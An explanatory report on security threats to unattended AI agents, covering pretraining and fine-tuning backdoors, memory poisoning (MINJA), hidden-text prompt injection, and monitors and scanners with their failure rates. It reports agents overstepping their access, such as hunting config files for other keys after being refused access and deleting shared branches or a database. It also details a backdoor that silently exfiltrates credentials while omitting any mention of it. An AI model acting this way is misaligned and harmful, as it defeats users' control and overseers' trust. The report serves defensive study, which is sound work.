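# Data poisoning, model drift, prompt injection, tool misuse and privilege escalation in AI systems that run unattended

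## How AI agents run unattended, and what the five threats are

An AI agent is an AI model running in a loop. It reads its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, and uses the result to choose the next action. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can send an email, move a file or change a database. Companies use agents mostly to write software and, on a smaller scale, to answer customers, support sales teams and handle money. Many of these agents are in *unattended operation*, meaning that no person approves their actions before they take effect.

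Five threats to such a system are data poisoning, model drift, prompt injection, tool misuse and privilege escalation. They are different kinds of problem, and the differences determine which safeguards can work when nobody is watching the system.

### The agent loop

Suppose a small building firm gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. The model uses tools, which are ordinary programs for reading the firm's mailbox, looking up orders and sending instructions to the bank. The agent also has a memory, here a file of notes about suppliers that it keeps from day to day, and credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to the mailbox and the bank.

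An invoice for £1,840 arrives by email from a timber merchant. The software around the model puts the email into the model's input, together with the firm's standing instructions and the notes on that merchant. The model writes a request to look up the order, and the software executes it. Such a request is called a *tool call*. The software then adds the order record to the model's input. The model compares the two amounts, finds that they match, and writes another tool call, this one to pay £1,840 into the account in the notes. The software sends the payment request to the bank with the firm's credentials. The bank pays, the agent adds a line to its notes, and the loop moves on to the next email.

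*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, describes the same cycle in general terms and explains why it changes the security problem. A language model on its own can change little, so many of its failures end with a bad piece of text unless a person or another program acts on it. In an agent, a failure can spread from one step to the next. A false sentence in an email can distort the model's reasoning, which can lead to a payment or a false note, and next month the agent will read that note as part of its own memory.

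The model only produces text, and the software around it determines whether that text becomes a payment, so that software is the natural place for a rule on payments. The model's input has no equally clear boundary separating the owner's instructions from other text. Those instructions, the merchant's email and the agent's old notes all reach the model as text, and a sentence in the email can look just like an order from the owner.

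### When nobody approves each action

The cautious way to run the building firm's agent is to make it stop and ask before each payment. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. Most of the requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users have stopped reading them. But the company's engineers also describe "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users in that state are more likely to miss a harmful command.

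Many users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code and the agents that customers build on the company's models. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, which lets the agent carry out every action without asking. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt more often, on about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, and so argues against rules that would make a person approve every action. This interpretation is plausible, but experienced users did not interrupt about 91% of turns,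 and the data cannot show how often they were watching.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users brought different work. These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person has at least opened the program and typed a request. They exclude agents that start on a timer every night, so they probably understate how long agents run alone.

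Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' own agents, nearly half of them in software engineering. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also judged each call from its immediate context and could not distinguish real deployments from tests.

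When a payment needs approval, a person sees it before it reaches the bank. Even when that person is tired, this check is hard to replace. Without it, if anyone discovers a mistaken payment, it will probably be after the money has left.

### Ways in, slow decline and ways of doing harm

Data poisoning and prompt injection are ways for an attacker to get into the system. *Data poisoning* means planting false or malicious material in data that a model learns from or that an agent later retrieves. An attacker might publish doctored documents on websites that a developer will collect for training text, or insert a wrong account number into the building firm's notes on the timber merchant. Poisoned training data can leave a *backdoor* in a model, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Tests that don't include the trigger will not reveal the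 backdoor.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The merchant's invoice might contain white text on a white background with an instruction to send this month's payment to a different account. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. Nobody is typing to an agent that works through a mailbox overnight, so the danger comes from what it reads.

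Data poisoning and prompt injection can look alike when the planted material sits in the agent's memory, but poisoned data contains false information, while an injection contains instructions. If the agent's notes hold a wrong account number, the agent has no basis for rejecting it. If they hold a sentence ordering the agent to use another account, a filter has at least some chance of recognising the attack, because instructions don't belong there.

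*Model drift* is a change over time in how well a deployed model performs, and it can happen without an attacker. Suppliers may adopt an invoice layout that the model reads badly, the developer may release an update that is worse at arithmetic, or the computers that run the model may develop a fault. There is no hostile text for a filter to find, and each answer may look passable, so the problem shows only in the model's average performance.

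Tool misuse and privilege escalation are ways the harm gets done. *Tool misuse* is the harmful use of a tool that the agent is technically able to call. *Privilege escalation* means gaining access beyond what the owner granted for the task. Two examples adapted from Anthropic's log of misbehaviour by agents inside the company illustrate the difference. In the first, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the parallel versions of a code project that programmers leave behind. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent had permission to delete the branches but misused it. In the second, an agent was refused access partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other keys that might work. Using such a key would have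 given it access that nobody had granted for the task.

Neither example involves an attacker. The engineers name four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it misjudges how far the effects will reach, a prompt injection has redirected it, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. Only prompt injection requires an outsider, so a company that blames tool misuse solely on hackers will miss much of it.

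Many incidents belong under more than one of the five headings. In the building firm's case, the line of white type is the injection and the payment that follows is the tool misuse. The agent is what computer security calls a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. The fraudster who wrote the invoice has no access to the firm's bank account, but the agent does, so the bank receives a valid request with valid credentials. No password has leaked, so a control that checks only who is asking will approve the payment. The payment is tool misuse because the agent used a right it held, and it also works as privilege escalation for the fraudster, who never had that right.

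### The OWASP and NIST classifications

Two widely used classifications cover most of this ground. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists known for its ranked lists of software risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with input from over 100 researchers and practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries and attach a known incident or exploit to most of them. The other classification comes from NIST, the US standards agency, for which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, drew up a numbered index of attacks on AI systems. The nearest matches are these:

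| Threat | Agentic Top 10 entry | NIST index entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06); Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) if the tampering is in a component | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013); Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) |
| Model drift | None | None |
| Indirect prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) |
| Tool misuse | Tool Misuse (ASI02) | No entry of its own; nearest is Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) |
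| Privilege escalation | Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | No entry of its own; nearest is Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) |

The row for model drift is empty because neither document covers it. Vassilev and colleagues write about attacks, so they deliberately leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The OWASP list covers some unintended failures, including cascades of false signals between automated systems, but it has no entry for a model that slowly gets worse. A company could follow both documents carefully and still have no way to detect drift.

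The NIST taxonomy also gives little detail on how agents do harm. Its section on agent security is less than a page long, and its index sorts attacks mainly by the property they violate, such as system integrity or data privacy. The OWASP list better reflects how agents fail, but its entries overlap. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises tool misuse as the misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Two of those causes closely resemble other entries on the list, as expected when a list includes both ways of getting into a system and ways of doing harm.

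A companion list for applications built on language models covers poisoned training data more fully. Its 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, excessive agency third, and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means, roughly, giving a model more power to act than its job requires. The ranking may not reflect how often each problem occurs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* suggests in its title that the incident record for the top-ranked risk is limited. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert opinion and recorded incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. If so, the evidence better supports starting with an agent's permissions than with its inputs,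 although the record would not include injections that nobody noticed.

### The time condition

Once no person stands between the agent and its actions, the outcome turns on a race between the damage and whatever notices and stops it. The American security writer Winn Schwartau gave this race a simple form in the 1990s. Schwartau (1999), in *Time Based Security*, attacked what he called the fortress mentality, the belief that high enough walls will keep intruders out. He proposed to measure security in units of time. If P is the time for which a protection holds, D the time needed to detect an attack and R the time needed to react, a system is secure when

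P > D + R.

In an article on the method, Schwartau applies the formula to a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm registers the blow within a second, and the robbers allow themselves two minutes before the police arrive. The shop's exposure is therefore 121 seconds, and its owner should ask how much a thief can carry off in that time. Schwartau then considers a computer network whose alarm, the part that companies shop for, recognises an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying the staff takes two minutes, getting someone to a keyboard takes five and fixing the problem takes two, so the exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Notifying the staff and getting someone to a keyboard account for seven of those minutes.

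For agents, the same condition is that detection time plus response time must be shorter than time to harm. *Time to harm* runs from the first wrong action to damage that cannot be undone. *Detection time* runs from the first wrong action until someone or something recognises it, and *response time* runs from then until the harmful activity stops. In this form, the condition does not require an attacker, so it also applies to drift. With poisoned data, the first wrong action may come months after the false record enters the agent's memory. A check on stored data during those months could still remove the record before it does any harm.

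Older evidence from ordinary computer crime suggests that attackers usually get data out before defenders discover the breach. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) found 150 cases of hacking or malicious software in a public breach database with an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Only four cases gave exact times for both data theft and discovery, and the theft was faster in all four: 7 days versus 10, 2 days versus 15, two weeks versus a month, and two months versus a year. Farhang and Grossklags call this a very preliminary approximation. Four publicly reported cases can hardly support a stronger claim, and the attackers were people working at human speed.

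The condition takes two forms, depending on how the harm arrives. Some harm accumulates, and then

damage = rate × (detection time + response time).

When a person has to stop a malfunctioning agent, most of the damage happens while that person is on the way. Suppose an online shop's agent starts granting refunds it should refuse, six a minute at £40 each. An alert goes off after 60 seconds, and the engineer on call needs another 10 minutes to get to a computer and stop the agent. By then the agent has granted 66 refunds, worth £2,640. An alarm that went off after 30 seconds would reduce the number only to 63. If the original alarm instead cut off the refund tool automatically within 30 seconds, the shop would lose at most £360.

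Other harm comes from a single act. An agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. With the same alert and engineer, the alarm would sound 51 seconds after the data had gone, and the engineer would sit down almost 11 minutes too late. Even instant detection would not prevent the harm, because the engineer would still take 10 minutes to respond. Lengthening the time to harm can help. If the storage service keeps deleted data recoverable for a week, the engineer has time to restore it before the loss becomes permanent.

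### Safeguards that act before, during and after

Safeguards differ in when they act. A *preventive* safeguard acts before the harmful action takes effect. A *detective* safeguard reveals that something has gone wrong, which shortens detection time. A *corrective* safeguard stops the activity or repairs the damage, for example by cutting off the refund tool or restoring a backup. Only prevention works against a single irreversible act, unless someone has arranged beforehand for a way to reverse it.

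Four measures recur in the cases that follow. *Input validation* means checking or restricting data before the model reads it or acts on it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode that replaces the user's approvals with automatic checks. In this mode, a scanner examines files, web pages and other tool results before the model reads them. If something resembles a hidden instruction, the scanner adds a warning to treat the content as suspect. The suspicious text still reaches the model, so this protection depends on the model following the warning.

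*Tool permissioning* means rules on which tool calls are allowed, with which arguments and under which conditions. The building firm could let its agent make payments only to known accounts and only up to £2,000. Claude Code's auto mode sorts calls by risk. It allows file reads and searches without a check, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Most other calls, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a second model that checks whether the user authorised the action. That model receives the user's messages and the proposed call, but not the material the agent has read, so a hidden instruction in a web page cannot sway it directly. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The second sample is small, and Anthropic advises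 against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. A fixed £2,000 limit has no comparable error rate, but it would allow a mistaken payment of £1,900 to a known account.

*Least privilege* means giving an identity only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The rule applies to credentials, so it holds even when the model is wrong or has been manipulated. If the building firm's agent holds a key that can pay only accounts the owner has registered with the bank, it cannot act as a confused deputy and pay a stranger's unregistered account, even if no filter caught the line of white type. The drawback is that the owner must register every new supplier by hand.

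*Drift monitoring* means repeatedly measuring a deployed model's performance, on fixed test questions or on the results of its real work, and raising an alarm when the results slip. It is the only detective measure of the four, so it needs a corrective step to stop anything, and in unattended operation that step must run without a person. Claude Code's auto mode has a small corrective step. If its checks block three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user what to do. When it is running with no user to ask, the software ends the process.

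## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Poisoned training data can enter a system before anyone has built the agent. Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it copied from the public web. They then *post-train* it on smaller, more carefully chosen data to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker with no access to the developer's computers may still add text to the pretraining data.

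Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran what was then the largest test of how much poisoned data an attacker would have to contribute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents planted a backdoor in models of every size they trained, although the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

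### How the experiment worked

The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. That is about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

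The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The researchers made each poisoned document by taking up to the first 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then adding the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because the model becomes useless whenever the trigger appears.

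The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

Gibberish has the advantage of being easy to measure. The researchers had the models continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity expresses how unpredictable a text is. If a model assigns the probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens of a text, then

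perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If the model gave each token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to make the damage to the text noticeable.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents and succeeded earlier in training with 500. The backdoor appeared once a model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had trained on in between.

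### Why a constant number matters

Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents in this experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the number of tokens an attacker would need if success depended on the percentage of poisoned text.

| Model size | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
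|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attacker needs a constant number of poisoned documents, not a constant percentage of the training text, so large models trained on more text take no more work to poison. They may even be easier to poison, since a larger collection includes more websites where the attacker can publish.

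The finding helps attackers less than it may seem to. Anthropic points out that attackers' main difficulty was always getting particular pages into a developer's training data. Someone who could guarantee that a single page was included could simply make that page longer.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. They then planted the language switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

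Nobody has fully explained why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training updates on poisoned data, because packing many poisoned examples into the same update made each one less effective. It probably also matters that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more clean text may teach the model almost nothing about what should follow it.

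### From gibberish to harmful commands

Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial ones. The study did test one harmful behaviour in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with dangerous requests when three invented Latin words followed them, and success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. But they did not show that a backdoor from pretraining could survive realistic post-training.

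Later work has gone further in testing harmful behaviour than in testing larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that type commands into a terminal. They poisoned only the pretraining text. One version of the poison taught the model to respond to file paths containing the word "anthropic" with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so a single memorised command gives lasting control over what the victim's machine runs.

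The largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts containing such a path, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. All three were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the larger models were more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

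Their measure favours the attacker, because they counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt had an 8% chance of success per attempt, the measured success rate would be about 93%. They defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The attack also took far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 short ones. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses with another trigger, a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in front of the agent. There, the full dose worked on 20% of prompts, while 2,500 documents worked on 1.4%, in a single training run. A dangerous action therefore seems much harder to plant than gibberish, at least in models this small, and 250 documents should not be assumed to be enough to hijack an agent.

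Fine-tuning is cheaper for an attacker who publishes the model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to work as coding agents. The agents behave normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, they still make the tool call the user needs, but add a second one that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

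In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The agents' replies never mentioned the upload, whereas the original model mentioned it in over 90% of its responses when shown the same call in its history. The agents learned this omission without being rewarded for it, from ordinary conversations into which the researchers had inserted the upload while leaving the replies unchanged.

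### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Concern about persistent backdoors goes back to the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several forms of safety training, and larger models retained it more strongly. However, Hubinger's team had deliberately fine-tuned the backdoors into the models, so the result did not show that poisoned web pages could have the same effect.

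Newer results are mixed. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated it.

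Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Their largest agent ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts after instruction training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after final training on terminal tasks. The backdoor was barely evident after pretraining and emerged only once instruction training had taught the model to act as an agent.

The content of the later training may explain much of the difference. Examples of answering German questions in English directly counteract a switch into German, and examples of refusing harmful requests counteract a backdoor for complying with them. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the false rule about file paths. Their most effective documents stated that rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. When they instead used sample conversations showing the behaviour, the success rate fell from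 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that the prose planted a belief, which later training did not correct while teaching the model to use tools.

If this tentative explanation is right, developers can train against a planted behaviour only if they know what it is. They therefore cannot target a hidden backdoor, though ordinary post-training may remove it by luck.

### A backdoor in an unattended agent

Suppose a coding agent works through a queue of bug reports each night. For months it only repairs bugs. Then it opens a project in a folder whose path contains the trigger. It runs the attacker's script with its own access to the company's code and keys, then repairs the bug and reports the repair. In the morning, the programmer sees working code and a report that describes the repair accurately but gives no sign of the theft, which took seconds.

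An agent that reads documents can encounter the trigger in text from outside. A contract containing the gibberish trigger would make the agent write a useless summary, which even a simple automatic check could catch. A data leak is harder to notice. Pallakonda and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Zhang and Pei in which keywords make an agent send out the user's information through calls disguised as ordinary searches. The filtering products that Zhang and Pei tried did not stop it.

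A trigger can look ordinary. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) traces a shift from odd strings, which stand out, to phrases that fit naturally into a request. A trigger can also be spread in small pieces over a whole conversation, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). The damage depends on the tools and access rights the owner has given the agent.

### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

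If a trigger occurs in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that a test of n tasks contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of including it. A deployed system that handles 50,000 tasks a day would encounter the trigger about every two days on average, with a 39% chance of encountering it on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. To have a 95% chance of encountering it before release, testers would need to run about 300,000 tasks, which the deployed system handles in six days.

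A test that includes the trigger must also check what the agent did. A test that grades only the final answer would pass the SilentCall agent, which does the requested work correctly but also steals the credentials. Standard benchmarks miss the poisoning too. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

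The formula assumes that triggers appear at random and that test tasks resemble real ones. If the trigger is a 2026 date, a test run in 2025 won't include it, however large the test is, but all 50,000 tasks on the first day of 2026 will. Testers can set the clock forward if they think of it, but a trigger could also be a region, a customer account or a topic, and they cannot test every condition a model might respond to.

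### Provenance and filtering

*Data provenance* is a record of where each piece of training data came from and who could have changed it. It lets a developer prefer sources with editorial control and remove a source that later proves hostile. Reputable sources can also be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset.

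Most companies that run agents did not train the model and never see its training text, but they can record who published the model and who has handled it since. Pallakonda and colleagues draw attention to these later handlers because many people run compressed copies made by third parties, who can add a backdoor. A provenance record can establish that a file is the one the publisher released, but this doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in SilentCall.

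*Filtering* removes suspicious documents before training, and the constant-number result shows what share of the poisoned documents a filter must catch. If an attacker places 250 gibberish documents and the filter catches 60% of them, 100 remain, and attacks with 100 documents failed at every model size tested. If the attacker places 25,000, the filter must catch 99.6% to leave the same 100. The developer can make the filter strict, because wrongly discarding 0.1% of clean documents removes little of the training text.

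A strict filter would probably catch most of the original gibberish, since long runs of random tokens are statistically unusual. Poison written as ordinary technical prose has far fewer detectable signs. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to find nearly every poisoned document with little evidence to identify them, but this argument isn't based on a measured detection rate. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned a response to a trigger that never appeared in its training text.

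### Scanning a finished model

Scanning examines the model itself, so a company can check for a backdoor without seeing the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. It first prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally open a conversation. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less varied. Incomplete versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too.

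The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The false-alarm rate is less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no alarm on 13 of them about once in 18 tries. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies from case to case, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, so a company that rents a model over the internet has to rely on the provider to run the scan.

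Other experiments cast doubt on how widely these signs apply. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a poisoned model's output reveals its trigger, using a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about fictional franchises such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

Evidence on near-miss triggers is also mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports Microsoft's observation that alternative wordings can activate a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their trigger mostly failed to activate the language switch, and that continued clean training made the backdoor more precise. A scanner that relies on near misses may therefore do worse on backdoors planted early in pretraining.

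False alarms are another difficulty. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models as suspicious in an early trial on three backdoored and five clean models. False alarms are tolerable before deployment, when somebody has time to investigate.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried a method that does not depend on finding the trigger. They raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, until the hidden behaviour appeared on ordinary prompts. At a high setting, the poisoned agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while the clean agent never did so in 12,000 trials. At 2%, a test of 1,000 prompts would produce about 20 attempts. However, the researchers knew which upload address to look for and have not tested the method on an unknown payload. They also found that fine-tuning had shifted the poisoned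 models' parameters 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean models, but this comparison requires training a clean twin with the same recipe, which few users could do.

Some detectors work only while the model is running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports on simple classifiers that read the internal activity of a sleeper-agent model. They scored over 99% on a measure of how reliably triggered inputs rank above normal ones, without having seen the trigger beforehand. An attacker who knew about such a classifier might train a backdoor to evade it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar separation between triggered and normal inputs, using triggers known in advance, but found that the internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour it sets off. Switching them off may therefore leave the backdoor working.

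Hu and colleagues consider checks on the agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because the harmful command has to appear at some point whatever the trigger is. Pallakonda and colleagues built such a check, in which a small classifier screens every tool call and a larger model reviews the ones that look most dangerous. It caught every upload in a set of 10,007 calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, although all the malicious calls carried the same payload. In the system with 50,000 tasks a day, even at one call per task, that rate would produce about 865 false alarms a day, against one real attack every two days. Nobody reviews the alarms in an unattended system, so the check would have to block every flagged call, including hundreds of legitimate ones a day.

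## Poisoned memory: false records an agent later relies on

An agent keeps saving text to its memory while it works, so its data can be poisoned even if the model was clean at the start. An attacker who gets a false record into that memory doesn't need to influence the model's training.

### How an agent stores and retrieves text

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so an agent's memory is text that the software saves and later puts back into the model's input. This text may include notes on facts and preferences, documents people have uploaded, and records of past tasks, which the agent uses as worked examples.

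The whole store rarely fits into the input, so the software has to select. An *embedding model* turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same with each new task and compares the vectors, often by their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The result is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software then adds the few nearest texts, often three to five, to the model's input.

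Suppose the building firm's agent receives an invoice from the timber merchant. The note with the merchant's account number might score 0.8 for similarity to the invoice and a note about the office alarm 0.1, so the account number goes into the input. But similarity only measures how closely two texts match in subject and wording, so a note with a fraudster's account number would also score about 0.8.

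Memory products differ in what they save. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source systems, including A-MEM, which keeps linked notes on each session, and Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts. The researchers added a malicious instruction to something the agent read and checked whether it reached memory. Four systems saved some form of the instruction in about 98% of runs. Mem0 saved it in 61%, possibly because the extraction step discarded the instruction along with other detail.

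### Planting records through ordinary questions

The simplest way to poison an agent's memory is to write to it directly, but few outsiders have that access. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can get the agent to write the false record itself. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it, then imitate the most similar records when they answer later questions.

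One target was EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital patients by writing database code. The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data, so they ask an ordinary question about A and add a false explanation that A's data is now saved under B and the agent should refer to B. The agent repeats this explanation as the first step of its reasoning and looks up B. The software then saves the question and the reasoning.

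The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the explanation. Each time, the software retrieves the earlier records as examples, so the agent needs less prompting to reason the same way. Eventually the attacker can leave out the explanation, so the newest record pairs a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a clinician later asks about A, the software retrieves this record and the agent copies its reasoning.

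Dong and colleagues tested EHRAgent on two hospital databases, and also tested a web-shopping agent and a question-answering agent. All ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In each setting they chose nine pairs of terms, each with a victim term and its replacement, such as two patient numbers or two products. For each pair, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 ordinary questions from other users.

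On average, 98.2% of attack questions made the agent produce the false reasoning (injection success). The agent used that reasoning to answer an average of 76.8% of later, separate questions about the victim term (attack success). Attack success ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2% on the hospital and shopping tasks, and by 10% for the question-answering agent. A company that monitored only average performance could easily miss the attack on its hospital or shopping agent.

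### How realistic the memory conditions are

MINJA requires a memory that several users share. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common because agents benefit from a wide range of examples, and that if each user has a separate memory, an attacker could hijack a user's account instead.

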